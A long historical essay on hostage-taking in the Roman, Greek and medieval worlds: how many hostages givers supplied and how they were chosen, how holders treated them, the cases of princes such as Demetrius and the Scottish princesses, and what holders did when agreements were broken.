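Population does not explain this range. Several small cities on the Greek island of Cephallenia each gave 20 hostages, as many as Antiochus III gave for an empire. Sardinia gave 230 in 176 BC, more than twice as many as Carthage had given. Population did limit the number in some cases. Rome asked Sparta for five hostages in 195 BC, when the city had so few citizens that losing several hundred would have crippled its army.

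Walker explains the numbers by the giver's form of government. She thought it too obvious to need an argument that the more valuable each hostage was, the fewer the holder needed. If one man decides whether to go to war, his son is at stake in every such decision. In an oligarchy (rule by a limited group of families), each councillor fears only for his own child, and councillors with no children abroad can outvote the rest, so the holder needs a hostage from most of the important families. A country of many independent tribes or towns requires a separate set from each. In a democracy thousands of people vote, and no manageable number of hostages could restrain them all. Walker suggests that this may partly explain why Rome preferred its subject states to have kings or oligarchies.

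Her Roman entries roughly fit this explanation. The median is 20 hostages for the five givers under a single ruler and about 120 for the other 21. Five is a tiny sample, though, and it includes Numidia, whose king supposedly owed 300.

Walker is suspicious of the figure 300 wherever it appears, because it was the traditional number of hostages in legend. Among the historical cases, only the 300 Carthaginians of 149 BC have firm support from a writer of the time. Several of the others come from treaties that nobody ratified, and it is hard to see why the details of failed negotiations would have survived when those of ratified treaties were so often lost.

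A case from Gaul shows what could happen when a holder took no hostages from one leading family. In 61 BC the Sequani and their German allies demanded hostages from the leaders of a rival people, the Aedui. All the leaders except Diviciacus handed over their children. Three years later, when the Aedui wanted Caesar's help against these enemies, Diviciacus was free to ask for it.

### Why the sons and not the fathers

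If the holder takes the leaders' children, the same people stay in charge, and the holder knows whom they are afraid for. Taking the leaders themselves would deprive an opposing faction of its best people, and the faction might fall apart, but Walker objects that others would soon replace them. The new leaders might be more capable, and they might see the hostages as rivals and feel no distress at putting them in danger. Older leaders were also more likely to die in custody.

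Walker calls these arguments common sense and says that no surviving ancient author makes them. Half of the Greek cases involve adults, so holders apparently did not always find them convincing. There was also a moral argument against taking children. Plutarch tells of a Spartan king, Agesipolis, who had been a hostage with other men in their prime. When someone remarked that their wives and children had not gone instead, he replied that it was right for the men to suffer for their own mistakes. The story may be invented, but the objection to making a child answer for a father's politics is a good one.

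The relatives that leaders gave as hostages were mostly their own children. Holders also took brothers and nephews, which Walker supposes was sometimes because closer relatives were missing or on bad terms with the family. A hostage's rank could override the other rules. Demetrius, a grandson of Antiochus III, was about ten when he went to Rome in 175 BC, although the treaty of 188 had set a minimum age of eighteen. He was more useful than an adult nobleman because he was the reigning king's son.

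### Who did the choosing

A defeated ruler who picked his own hostages could send people whose deaths would not trouble him, or use the treaty to get rid of his rivals. The holder therefore usually controlled the selection. Walker examined twelve treaties in which only one side gave hostages, and the holder chose or approved them in at least eleven.

The holder's best protection was to ask for people by name. Scipio did this with Antiochus III in 190 BC, and Caesar with the Treveri of northern Gaul in 54 BC. When Perseus of Macedon and Genthius of Illyria exchanged hostages, each king received the people he had asked for. To name people, the holder needed good information about the giver's court, which he might get from exiles or local allies. If he lacked it, he could let the giver propose names but keep a veto himself, as Roman commanders seem to have done with Carthage in 201 BC and Sparta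 in 195.

Antony apparently had no such control in Commagene, whose king he had failed to defeat. An ancient historian calls the two hostages Antony received there undistinguished. The report may come from Dellius, an officer who deserted Antony for his rival and had reason to make the campaign look feeble.

A giver might also send impostors. The Italian leader Popaedius Silo reportedly handed over slave children in place of his own. Walker thinks such a trick could only gain time, since an informer was likely to expose it and a slave would struggle to pass as a nobleman's son for years.

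In truces, by contrast, the party that wanted peace seems to have supplied the hostages, often from among its own families. If so, they came from the people who least needed restraining. Walker thinks this may have happened in Carthage in 203 BC and in Aetolia in 191. The Carthaginians broke the truce of 203 by seizing Roman grain ships, even though Scipio was holding hostages. That would make sense if the war party had decided to seize the ships and the hostages were the peace party's sons, but the sources do not identify them.

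### Augustus asks for women

The evidence that Augustus demanded women as hostages is a sentence by the Roman biographer Suetonius, who calls them "a new type of hostages" and says that certain barbarian peoples had disregarded male hostages. The French scholar Aymard argued that these peoples were Germans, and Walker agrees.

Only four Roman episodes involving female hostages after 389 BC are on record, and this is the only one in which the Roman state clearly demanded them. Two of the others were plots to seize a politician's relatives during civil conflicts. The fourth is uncertain, because the women Pompey displayed after his eastern campaigns may have been another ruler's hostages whom he had captured.

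Holding a chief's son hostage would not restrain a chief who thought a young warrior should be ready to die anyway, though a Roman senator might assume that the son was the most precious person in the household. Walker suggests that giving women may already have been a custom among these peoples. Augustus also let them replace their hostages as often as they liked. The Latin could mean that they could take the hostages back, but then everyone would have done so at once, making the demand pointless.

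If women worked at least as well as men as hostages, it is odd that the Romans had not asked for them earlier. Walker suggests that Rome also wanted to befriend the people who would one day govern its neighbours, and only men governed. This is a guess, since no ancient author says the Romans chose hostages for this purpose.

### How a hostage lost value

A suitable hostage could become unsuitable within ten years. The simplest reason was death, which the Aetolian treaty dealt with. The problem was greater for Carthage, which owed hostages for decades. Anyone who met the age limits in 201 BC would have been between 47 and 63 by 168. After so long abroad, he would have been a stranger to most of his relatives, and his family might have lost its influence in the city.

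Walker concludes that Rome must have exchanged its Carthaginian hostages for new ones from time to time. The Roman historian Livy reports that Rome gave back a hundred in 199 BC and another hundred in 181, and the total is more than Carthage had supplied under the treaty. However, Livy's verb normally means "give back", and Moscovich points out that Rome may also have been holding Carthaginians from the failed truce of 203, in which case it could have been sending hostages home without replacing them.

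A change in the balance between factions had the same effect as age. In 168 BC a Numidian prince asked the Senate to swap one of the Carthaginian hostages for Hanno, whose father Hamilcar probably led the party most hostile to Numidia. The Numidians now saw Hamilcar as the dangerous man, but Rome did not hold his son. The senators thanked the prince but declined, because they thought it unfair to let Numidia choose Carthage's hostages.

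A hostage could stop serving as security when a new ruler took the throne. Demetrius had gone to Rome as security for his father, Seleucus IV of Syria, but by 164 BC Seleucus was dead and Demetrius's young cousin, Antiochus V, was king. Demetrius had a claim to the throne himself, so Antiochus had no reason to want him back and might even hope that Rome would kill his rival if he broke his word. Demetrius told the Senate that it was unjust to detain him on his cousin's account, and Polybius evidently agreed. The Senate refused to let him go because it thought his release would harm Roman interests.

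Some rulers asked for the return of relatives they wanted dead. Around the start of the first century AD, the Parthian king Phraataces, who had come to power when his father was assassinated, demanded that Augustus return his four half-brothers, who, unlike him, were legitimate sons. Augustus refused, and Walker thinks they would certainly have been killed if returned. No formal treaty lay behind their stay in Rome, so they were not hostages in the strict sense, but their case shows that a holder could keep a foreign prince who no longer restrained anyone as a possible replacement king. Around 20 BC Augustus sent an Armenian prince named Tigranes home with an army to replace his brother on the throne.

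### What the Middle Ages changed

Early medieval rulers chose hostages much as the Romans had. In 655, when King Oswiu of Northumbria fought the neighbouring kingdom of Mercia, his son Ecgfrith was a hostage at the court of the Mercian queen, Cynewise. Lavelle thinks she may have received the boy in her own right. The University of St Andrews article notes that historians have paid little attention to women such as Cynewise who held or released hostages.

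Prestige could also influence how many hostages a ruler wanted. Under an Irish law text from around 700, a ruler's status depended partly on the hostages he held and on where he kept them. A king seeking status therefore had a motive to take hostages from as many lesser rulers as possible, even if none was likely to rebel.

From the eleventh century hostages were used for more purposes, and this changed who was given. In *Hostages in the Middle Ages* Kosto argues that early medieval hostageship had depended on kinship and alliances among the elite, and Lavelle quotes his description of the later practice as "more de-individualized, commercialized, and bureaucratic". Women also appear more often among the later hostages. They could be valuable to their holders as well as to their fathers, because a holder might control a woman's marriage, as King John did with the two Scottish princesses.

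"De-individualized" means that the hostage's identity mattered less. A Roman general wanted a particular man's son because that man would decide between peace and war. A creditor wanted enough people of sufficient rank or wealth to make sure he was paid. Kosto also discusses later medieval hostages who represented a community, such as a town, instead of a father. This had ancient precedents. Cleomenes of Sparta, for example, once took twenty citizens of Argos whom the sources do not describe as noble.

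Ransoms combined the two kinds of hostage. Richard I of England, David II of Scotland and James I of Scotland were freed under treaties, made in 1193, 1357 and 1424, in which hostages guaranteed the payment. Kinship continued to matter, and in 1526 Francis I of France still had to leave two of his sons in Spain when he was released.

Another medieval device was the conditional hostage, who stayed at home and promised to enter custody only if the main party defaulted. Early Irish law already had something close to this, a guarantor called an *aitire* ("between-man"), whom a lord could claim for ten days if someone failed to pay compensation after a dispute. The arrangement was much less of a burden on honest givers, because nobody lost any freedom while the agreement held. But it was riskier for the holder, because after a default he had to rely on a second promise, that the guarantor would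 turn up.

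## How hostages were held and treated

A conditional hostage might never leave home, but other hostages stayed with a recent enemy for anywhere from an afternoon to decades. In *Roman Conduct toward Foreign Hostages*, Walker counts the places of detention that ancient authors mention.

| Holder | Army camp | Subject or allied territory | Holder's own territory | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
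| Greek | 3 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 22 |
| Roman | 17 | 3 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Other | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

### Camps, castles and neutral cities

Half of the Greek hostages and half of the Roman ones lived in the holder's own territory, where escape was hardest and the holder could easily reach them. Most of the other Roman hostages were held in army camps. A Roman commander had authority to negotiate as well as fight, so beaten enemies delivered their hostages directly to him, whereas Greek states usually dealt with each other through embassies. Walker thinks hostages could spend a year or more with the army. The general wanted them close until he was sure the fighting was over, and he could not easily spare troops to escort them to Rome. He may also have been keeping them for his triumph.

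Keeping hostages near their own people was risky. Carthage held its Spanish hostages at New Carthage, within reach of the tribes that had given them. When Scipio captured the city in 209 BC, he returned the hostages to their families in exchange for alliances with Rome. Caesar left Gallic hostages under guard at Noviodunum, a town of his allies the Aedui, and lost control of them when the Aedui changed sides and attacked the garrison.

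The six Greek cases under "elsewhere" involve a third state that looked after the hostages, although two of them come from late and doubtful sources. In 219 BC the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, agreed to an alliance with Messene on condition that the children of Messene's ambassadors live in Sparta as hostages. In 173 BC quarrelling debtors and creditors in Aetolia both gave hostages, who went to Corinth. In 168 BC Perseus of Macedon offered to pay King Eumenes of Pergamum to arrange a peace with Rome. Eumenes was to send hostages to Cnossus in Crete to guarantee that he would try, but the deal fell through.

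According to Walker, a third state kept the hostages because the parties were close to equal, and whichever side held them would have become the stronger. Messene was also about to join the League as a full member, which would have been awkward if the League held its children. But the keeper did not have to be neutral. Sparta was Messene's old enemy, and Walker suspects that a keeper's bias reflected the real balance of power. She found no case of Rome using a third state, probably because Rome seldom dealt with anyone as an equal.

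Having a third party keep the hostages also reduces what Williamson called the expropriation hazard, because the party that might want to keep them does not have them. But if the giver breaks the agreement, the wronged party must persuade the keeper to act, which could make punishment less likely.

### Guests under guard

In 215 BC a Roman commander returned from putting down a revolt in Sardinia. He delivered the tribute to the treasury officials, the grain to the magistrates who ran the markets, and the hostages to the urban praetor, the magistrate responsible for justice in the city. The hostages were evidently a public responsibility. Three years later Rome was holding hostages from Tarentum and Thurii, two Greek cities in southern Italy, in a public building called the Hall of Liberty. The guards were so lax that a Tarentine envoy was able to talk the hostages into escaping. They got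 about fifty miles before the Romans caught and executed them.

After the war with Hannibal, the Senate spread its Carthaginian hostages among small towns in central Italy, including Norba, Setia and Fregellae. In 199 BC Carthaginian envoys told the Senate that the hostages at Norba were uncomfortable, and the Senate moved them. The hostages at Setia, as sons of leading men, had many slaves and were apparently buying more.

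After a slave revolt near Setia in 198 BC, the praetor ordered the region's hostages to stay in private houses, which made sense only if they had been free to go out in public. In the same order, he had Carthaginian prisoners of war held in public jails, in shackles weighing at least ten pounds. Some scholars doubt that the revolt happened, but Walker accepts it, and even an invented story would reflect what Romans thought normal.

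The Romans also made hostages walk in their captor's triumph, which Walker considers humiliating but brief. Alexander the Great reportedly displayed hostages to a besieged Indian city to persuade the defenders to surrender by showing them how healthy the hostages were.

Not all hostages were treated this well. Polybius and Livy both hint that the Carthaginians had abused the women they held at New Carthage. When the city fell, the wife of a Spanish chief asked Scipio for guards she could trust, and he did not at first understand why. The story flatters Scipio so much that it is hard to know how much to believe. Walker concludes that hostages were more like guests than prisoners, but she thinks other abuses by Romans are probably missing from the record, since most surviving authors favoured Rome.

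### Leverage or ties

Historians disagree about why holders treated hostages hospitably. If hostages were leverage, the holder needed them alive and within reach, and they mattered because someone at home feared for them. Treating them decently would then have been ordinary prudence, since a hostage's father might have an army.

Alternatively, the years in custody may have been valuable in themselves. A boy who grew up at a foreign court learned its language, made friends there and might one day rule at home. In the 1920s the anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued that accepting a gift obliges the recipient to give something in return. If a hostage was a kind of gift, a king who sent his son was showing trust, and the holder owed him the boy's care and eventual return. Obligations as well as a threat would then tie the two families together. Parks argues that some marriages worked as hostage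 arrangements, which brings the two readings closer, since ruling families often married to become kin.

Some evidence suggests that hostages formed ties with those who held them. In *Conclusion*, Walker argues that hostages in Rome absorbed Roman customs and became dependants of the general who had demanded them. Kaljusaar, citing Parks, gives the medieval example of Duncan II of Scotland, who grew up in England as a hostage, became a knight there, and won the Scottish throne in 1094 with English support.

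A holder could also want both to give hostages a real education and to keep them in his power. Sertorius, a rebel Roman general who controlled much of Spain in the 70s BC, opened a school for the sons of local chiefs, who sent them without any formal agreement. He paid the boys' fees, dressed them like the sons of Roman senators and gave them gold pendants for good work. The chiefs were delighted, but when some of them later deserted him, he killed or enslaved some of the pupils.

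A holder had good reason to educate a hostage and send him home early if he wanted a friend on a foreign throne, but little reason to do either if he only wanted leverage.

### Demetrius of Macedon

Demetrius, the younger son of Philip V, was in his early teens when he came to Rome in 197 BC. Three years later he walked in the triumph of Flamininus, the general who had defeated his father. Rome then needed Philip's help against Antiochus III and used Demetrius as leverage, letting Philip know that he might get his son back. Philip helped, and in 191 the Senate sent Demetrius home.

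He had also made friends in Rome. When Greek cities brought complaints against Philip in the winter of 184/183, Philip sent Demetrius to answer them. Demetrius argued the case badly, but the Senate acquitted Philip and presented the verdict as a favour to Demetrius, which must have annoyed his father. In the spring of 183 a Roman commission visiting Greece openly courted Demetrius and hinted that Perseus, his older half-brother and rival for the throne, was illegitimate.

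The brothers began to plot against each other, and Perseus accused Demetrius of treason. Philip sent envoys to Italy to investigate and had Demetrius watched. Demetrius admitted to his guardian that he planned to flee to Rome. In a letter, Flamininus supposedly denied responsibility for Demetrius's ambitions. Philip had Demetrius killed. According to Livy, Philip learned shortly before his own death that someone had bribed the envoys and that the letter was a forgery.

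Polybius disliked Philip, and Livy tells the story like a tragedy, so the details are suspect. In *The Termination of Hostageship*, Walker wonders whether the letter was genuine. One of the envoys accused of the forgery fled to Italy, which would be an odd choice if he had forged a Roman's seal and helped to get Rome's favourite killed. She also notes that over the next thirty years the Senate encouraged rebels and pretenders in several kingdoms, and she suspects that Demetrius was an early victim of this policy. But most of those cases came after his death, so they are weak support for such a serious charge.

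Demetrius's ties to Rome were real, whoever wrote the letter, and they helped to get him killed. They bound him to Roman senators but did nothing to bring his father, Philip, closer to Rome, and Philip came to see him as a foreign agent. This is a problem for the gift reading, in which a hostage is supposed to connect two families.

### Antiochus and the house in Rome

The ties reading fits Antiochus better. He was the younger son of Antiochus III and one of the twenty hostages that Syria owed under the treaty of 188 BC. The Romans built him a house at public expense. It must have been a good house, since the wealthy poet Lucilius later owned it. This is the earliest firm evidence that the Roman state paid anything towards a hostage's living costs.

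Antiochus's nephew Demetrius replaced him as a hostage, and Antiochus then became king of Syria as Antiochus IV. Livy has his ambassador tell the Senate that people of every class in Rome had treated him as a king and not as a hostage. Livy probably wrote the speech himself, and it is very flattering to Romans. But Antiochus never openly opposed Rome as king, even when a Roman envoy drew a circle around him in the dust and told him to answer the Senate's demands before stepping out of it. Walker allows that he may have been grateful, or may have had a less noble motive. He had seen Roman power up close for years, which could have made him cautious even if he felt no affection for Rome.

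### The escape of Demetrius of Syria

His replacement, Demetrius of Syria, grew up in Rome and lived comfortably there. He had slaves and a large circle of companions, whom he invited to dinner whenever he ate at home. He hunted as far away as Circeii, about sixty miles to the south, apparently without anyone questioning it. He once met his cousin Ptolemy VI, the exiled king of Egypt, more than twenty miles outside the city. Ptolemy was travelling on foot to ask for the Senate's help, and Demetrius offered to equip him like a king, but Ptolemy declined.

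Demetrius lived comfortably but was not free to leave. When his young cousin became king of Syria in 164 BC, Demetrius asked to go home, and the Senate refused. The murder of a Roman envoy, Gnaeus Octavius, in 162 gave him another chance to ask. He did so against the advice of his friend Polybius, and the Senate refused again.

Polybius was one of about a thousand Achaeans whom the Romans deported to Italy on suspicion of having favoured Perseus in his war with Rome. He was not strictly a hostage, and Roos (2022) points out in *Polybius the Non-hostage* that no surviving ancient author calls him one. The Romans promised the deportees a trial but never held it, and only about 300 were left when the Senate let them go in 151 BC. Polybius was luckier than most, because the sons of a Roman general got him permission to stay in Rome.

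He helped Demetrius plan an escape. An agent arranged the transport, and Demetrius told only a few trusted people. He kept to his usual routine and announced that he was going hunting at Circeii. According to Roos, he also had two places to live and could be missing from either without arousing suspicion. He had left Roman territory before anyone who wanted to stop him found out.

Some scholars suspect that senators friendly to Polybius knew about Demetrius's plan to escape. Rome may also have relied on the prince's word instead of guards. Walker compares him with the hostages in an Irish poem about the rights of kings, who wore no fetters and received fine rooms, a horse and a gold-studded sword in return for an oath not to escape. A similar oath would explain both Demetrius's freedom and his eagerness for a formal release. Walker calls this speculation, and no ancient author mentions such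 an oath.

Demetrius took the Syrian throne, but the Senate resented his escape and encouraged a rebel governor against him. A Roman commission later persuaded the Senate to recognise him, though it did so grudgingly. In 153 BC the Senate endorsed a pretender, Alexander Balas, who claimed to be a son of Antiochus IV, and in 150 Demetrius died fighting him. As king, Demetrius had carefully kept the peace with Rome despite these provocations. His Roman upbringing may explain this, but a weaker king had good reason to avoid war with Rome anyway.

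The cases of the three princes suggest that Rome took hostages for leverage and then found other uses for them. The ties that formed were mostly personal, and the Senate ignored those ties when they were inconvenient.

### Going home

*The Termination of Hostageship* finds no surviving account of a hostage who went home because the agreement had run its course, probably because such releases were too ordinary to mention. In almost all the recorded releases, the holder wanted something in return, roughly as Mauss would lead one to expect. Around 153 BC the same Demetrius of Syria, by then king and under threat from Balas, released the Judaean hostages he was keeping under guard in Jerusalem, hoping that the Jewish leader Jonathan Maccabaeus would support him in return. Jonathan accepted the hostages but sided with Balas, who had promised more.

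Other releases look more like generosity. The Thracian king Cotys had given his son Bithys to Perseus as a hostage, and the Romans captured Bithys in their war with Perseus. When Cotys offered to ransom him in 167 BC, the Senate scolded the king but sent the hostages home without a ransom.

### Two sisters at King John's court

Medieval financial records can show a hostage's daily life in much more detail. *The Princesses who might have been Hostages* (Weikert 2016) traces Margaret and Isabella of Scotland through the English crown's accounts. Under the Treaty of Norham, their father, William the Lion, sent them to England in 1209 to marry King John's sons Henry and Richard. Henry was then about two years old. The surviving text of the treaty does not call the sisters hostages, but it mentions no hostages at all, even though William certainly handed over others.

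The princesses were expensive to keep, and one English lord, Geoffrey fitz Piers, paid a fine of ten goshawks to avoid having them as his wards. For much of 1212 to 1214 they travelled with the royal court to Windsor, Winchester, Corfe Castle and elsewhere, often with the queen. They were also accompanied by John's niece Eleanor of Brittany, whom he kept in comfortable captivity because she had a claim to the English throne. John bought the sisters dark green dresses and fur-lined robes, and once supplied them with fifty pounds of almonds and a hundred pounds of figs.

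John may also have used the Scottish king's daughters for display. In March 1212 he knighted their brother Alexander, the heir to Scotland, and in the same month the sisters travelled to Winchester with John's own horses and grooms. Weikert thinks they may have attended the ceremony. If so, the guests saw three of the Scottish king's legitimate children under John's control.

William had paid most of the money he owed by 1211, but John kept the sisters and the other hostages. In Magna Carta, John promised to treat Alexander's sisters and hostages as he would those of his own barons, which meant returning them. John repudiated the charter, and later versions left the clause out. The deadline for Margaret's marriage to Henry passed in 1217. Three years later, a new agreement required the English to find the sisters honourable husbands or send them home.

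In 1221 Margaret married Hubert de Burgh, the most powerful minister in England, though he came from a minor landowning family and did not yet have a title. Isabella's position was still unclear. In November 1222 the young Henry III bought horses for her journey "to her own country" but also ordered bed linen and clothes for her in London. In 1225, aged at least twenty-seven, she married Roger Bigod, heir to the earldom of Norfolk, who was probably thirteen.

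On paper, the arrangement was meant only to make the two royal houses kin by marriage. But John gained more by keeping the sisters unmarried, because he could go on promising them in marriage. Weikert suspects that he would have put off their weddings until somebody forced him to act. She also suggests that the sisters may have legally become hostages once the promised marriages fell through, although nothing about their daily lives changed.

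The Scots remembered the broken promise for a long time. The kings were still dealing with it in a treaty of 1237, and in the 1260s a monk at Melrose Abbey listed the handover of the princesses among the great events of the past. The gift reading does not explain much if it fits resentment as well as it fits friendship, and someone who favours it can account for the Scots' resentment by saying that a gift that brings nothing back leaves a grievance.

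### The boys of Livonia and Prussia

The records are much thinner for the Baltic, so Kaljusaar has to guess at a good deal. In the early years the conquerors sent hostages abroad. Bishop Albert of Livonia received about thirty boys from the Livs in 1200 and took them to Germany the next year. The Teutonic Order, made up of German warrior monks, sent Prussian hostages to Magdeburg in the 1230s. Once the conquerors had built enough castles, they kept the boys locally. For example, they held some thirty at Bartenstein in the early 1260s and twelve at Heilsberg.

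Several powers had conquered Livonia together, and they divided the hostages' upkeep in the same way as the land. Under a document of 1232, some German merchants who owned a third of the region of Semigallia paid nothing for hostages while they stayed in Mežotne castle, but owed a third of the cost of the Semigallian hostages if they left. Holders also quarrelled over who had the boys, because holding a district's hostages helped to prove a claim to it.

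Kaljusaar thinks the boys' holders were more likely raising loyal local leaders than training missionaries. He finds no direct evidence for the prominent theory that the boys went to monasteries and came home as missionaries. The Order's own convents did not train missionaries, and the boys were heirs to warriors. Baptism may have helped, because a holder could become a boy's godfather. Kaljusaar suggests that Berthold, a Livish chief's son, may have been named after a godfather, since he shared his name with a bishop and with the master of a crusading order.

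Such a plan failed badly with Henry Monte, the best-known Prussian hostage. His father, a nobleman of Natangia, surrendered him after the crusaders conquered the region in 1239, when he was perhaps between ten and fifteen. He was sent to Magdeburg, where a wealthy citizen named Hirtzhals was kind to him, and he probably went home in the early 1250s. When the Prussians rebelled in 1260, the Natangians chose him as their leader. He defeated the Teutonic Knights repeatedly because he knew how they fought. Other Prussians whom the Order had brought up lured knights into ambushes by calling out to them in German.

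This is one famous case, and the chronicler who tells it was interested in rebels. He would have had little to write about a former hostage who went home after ten years and quietly served his new lords. But winning a hostage over carried its own danger, because the closer he came to his holders, the less his own people trusted him. Demetrius of Macedon had this problem, and so did Gottschalk, a Wendish prince from the southern Baltic coast. Gottschalk spent his youth as a hostage in Germany and returned to rule a largely pagan people, who overthrew him in 1066, possibly because he seemed too German and too Christian.

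### Ordinary hostages

Most of the hostages whose lives in custody are known in any detail were royal children. Antiochus had his own house, but nobody recorded where the other nineteen Syrian hostages lived. Walker doubts that hostages from the Boii, a Gallic people in northern Italy, enjoyed the freedoms of a Macedonian prince, partly because the Boii were less able to retaliate if Rome mistreated their hostages. Armenas of Sparta is the only formal hostage on record who died a natural death in Roman custody, but Rome held Carthaginian hostages for about half a century, so others must have died without any surviving author mentioning it.

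Just as little is known about the Baltic boys. Kaljusaar notes that the chronicles never give their exact ages. One hostage from the Curonians, a people of what is now western Latvia, appears in the records only because a papal official complained in 1230 that someone in Riga had stabbed him to death. The city's authorities answered that the killer was avenging his brother, a monk who had died in a Curonian raid three years earlier. The Curonians had surrendered only the year before the complaint, so the raid happened before the victim became a hostage.

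## What happened when the agreement was broken

When a giver broke its promise, its hostages became forfeit, and the holder claimed the right to kill them. He could instead maim them, imprison them, keep them as before or send them home. Whatever he chose, he could also go to war with the giver.

It is hard to say which of these Rome usually chose. Many peoples revolted after giving Rome hostages, but in *The Termination of Hostageship* Walker finds only five revolts in which an ancient author mentions the hostages, and only three in which the author says what happened to them.

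In the other two cases, the sources record a threat to the hostages but not what happened to them. In 189 BC the city of Same, on the Greek island of Cephallenia, surrendered and gave hostages, then decided to fight. The Romans sent the hostages up to the walls to arouse the defenders' pity. In AD 9 the Sugambri, a German people, rebelled, and the geographer Strabo wrote that they had betrayed their hostages, blaming the Sugambri for whatever Rome did next.

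The three groups whose fate is recorded fared very differently. In 152 BC the Nergobriges of Spain gave the Roman commander Marcellus a hundred horsemen, probably to secure a truce for talks, while other Nergobriges attacked Roman troops elsewhere. They said the attack was a mistake, but Marcellus sold the horses, imprisoned the men and went on treating the territory as hostile.

Three years later Carthage defied Rome after giving up its 300 hostages. Walker thinks Rome's further demands were so extreme that they drove the Carthaginians to fight despite any fear for their children. The Romans destroyed the city without mercy. They could lawfully have killed the hostages, but kept them in honourable custody for the rest of their lives.

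Sertorius treated his hostages worst, killing some of the boys at his school in Osca and selling others into slavery after their peoples deserted him in 73 or 72 BC. He was an exile who depended on winning battles against his countrymen, and Walker reads the killings as a desperate attempt to regain control. The story may come partly from a hostile source, but Plutarch, who wrote Sertorius's biography, took it as proof that Sertorius's earlier mildness had been an act. After Sertorius died, his successor Perpenna sent the surviving boys home to calm their families.

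### Holders who killed

In 212 BC the Romans whipped the runaway hostages of Tarentum and Thurii and threw them from the Tarpeian Rock, a cliff in Rome. Neither city had yet rebelled, so the punishment was for the hostages' own escape. The hostages' friends and relatives were so outraged that both cities went over to Hannibal. Walker considers the execution lawful but short-sighted. The Romans apparently did not think of executing only some of the hostages, which would have punished the escape and preserved Rome's hold on both cities.

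According to Roman legend, when the towns of Cora and Pometia rebelled in the early years of the Republic, the Romans punished them by killing the hostages they had given. The Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus has a Roman politician defend the killings as a lesson to anyone who might give Rome hostages in future. The speech is probably invented, but deterrence is the best reason a holder could have for killing a hostage who had done nothing wrong.

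That reason does not seem to apply to the family of Cleomenes III of Sparta. He gave his mother and two sons to Ptolemy III of Egypt in return for military aid, and concern for them kept him from making a separate peace with Macedon. After losing the war he joined them in Alexandria, where the next Ptolemy kept them all as virtual prisoners. Cleomenes died trying to fight his way to the harbour. The Egyptians then killed his mother, his sons and his mother's attendants, though there was no longer anyone for the hostages to restrain. Walker adds that the killing was wasteful, since a living heir of Cleomenes might have given Egypt some influence in Greece.

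According to *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, people in medieval Europe often broke agreements secured by hostages, but holders rarely executed the hostages. Bachrach reports that Matthew Bennett reached a similar conclusion about the twelfth century, even for wars between Christians and Muslims.

One exception comes from Ireland, where Diarmait, king of Leinster, gave his son Conchobhar to Ruadri of Connacht around 1170 and then rebelled. According to *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (Beach Combing, 2012), from a popular history blog, Ruadri first warned Diarmait that he was risking his son's head, and sent him the head when Diarmait rebelled again.

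A far larger killing took place in 1191 at Acre, on the coast of modern Israel. Crusaders had captured the city, and Saladin, the Muslim ruler, had agreed to free Christian prisoners and return the relic of the Holy Cross. The crusaders held Muslims from the city as security for his promise, though these were prisoners of war rather than hostages in the strict sense. According to the Latin chronicle *Itinerarium Peregrinorum et Gesta Regis Ricardi* (Medieval Sourcebook), Richard I of England waited three weeks past the deadline. His men then killed more than three thousand of the prisoners, by the count of the Muslim chronicler Baha al-Din.

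Newcomb (2016) quotes the motives for the killings that Baha al-Din heard at the time. Some said the crusaders were avenging their own men who had died in captivity. Others said Richard was about to march on Ascalon and did not want to leave so many enemy soldiers behind him. Richard wrote to the abbot of Clairvaux that Saladin had failed to keep the agreement. All three explanations could be true. The crusaders killed the common soldiers and those with no money, which suggests that a prisoner's ransom value could save his life.

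### Cnut's hostages

The Danish king Swein conquered England in 1013 and took hostages. The historian Alice Hicklin argues, in an essay summarised by Bachrach, that he demanded them from every shire. Swein died the next year, and the English leaders called back Æthelred, the king he had driven out.

Swein's son Cnut was in Lindsey, in what is now Lincolnshire, when Æthelred arrived with an army. The entry for 1014 in the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, translated in dot-domesday's *The Vikings Return*, describes what followed. Cnut's forces were not ready to fight, so he left with his fleet and abandoned the local people. Æthelred's army burned them out and slaughtered them. Cnut sailed south to Sandwich in Kent, put ashore the hostages who had been given to his father, and cut off their hands, ears and noses.

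Hicklin thinks Cnut meant the hostages to survive, so that the sight of them would remind people that the English had broken faith. Bennett and Weikert note that disfigurement carried particular meanings in that society. If Hicklin is right, the punishment would have stayed visible for decades, unlike an execution. Cnut gave up his hold on the hostages' families when he put the hostages ashore, but he was leaving England and may have thought he could no longer use it.

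The English may not have broken their agreement, because they had given their hostages to Swein and Swein was dead. Walker raises the possibility that a holder's death could cancel an ancient hostage agreement, and perhaps some of the English saw their position this way, though Cnut evidently did not. Hicklin is surprised that so few writers of the time commented on the mutilations, since such acts were rare.

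### Prison, ransom and waiting

A forfeit hostage could still be worth a great deal if he was alive and healthy. Bachrach reports Rémy Ambühl's argument that becoming prisoners of war guaranteed the lives of the eight English hostages from Rouen. It also left them to rely on their families and friends, because the English crown took no responsibility for freeing them, even though one of them was John Talbot, earl of Shrewsbury.

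The Rouen hostages were security for a commander who was unable, rather than unwilling, to deliver all the fortresses and the large ransom he had promised. They lost their freedom anyway. In Raub's terms, they compensated the French for a failure that no threat could have prevented.

Francis I of France won his release from captivity in 1526 by handing over two sons, then repudiated the treaty that had freed him. The Wilson Center's *Why Taking Hostages Is Such a Potent Tool in Warfare* notes that one of the boys, the future Henry II, was seven at the time of the exchange, and that Spain held them for four years.

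The hostages had failed to secure the treaty, but they still gave Spain leverage. It had released Francis but kept his sons, and he would eventually have to negotiate to get them back. Killing them would have thrown that leverage away. Francis presumably understood this when he repudiated the treaty. He could expect his sons to suffer a long detention but not to die, and he decided, without giving them a say, that he could bear it.

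Being legally a hostage rather than a captive may have given a person some protection. When Charles of Anjou took the kingdom of Sicily from King Manfred in the thirteenth century, he blinded Manfred's three young sons and kept them in harsh captivity until they died. Their sister Beatrice eventually went free, married and had children. Bachrach reports Parks's point that the boys were captives and that only Beatrice might count as a hostage.

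But the boys had a claim to their father's throne, which made them dangerous, and Beatrice had a half-sister who was queen of Aragon. Either fact could explain the difference, even if the law played no part. In the same collection of essays, Gordon McKelvie argues that rank mattered more than legal status in deciding how a captor treated someone.

### Letting them go

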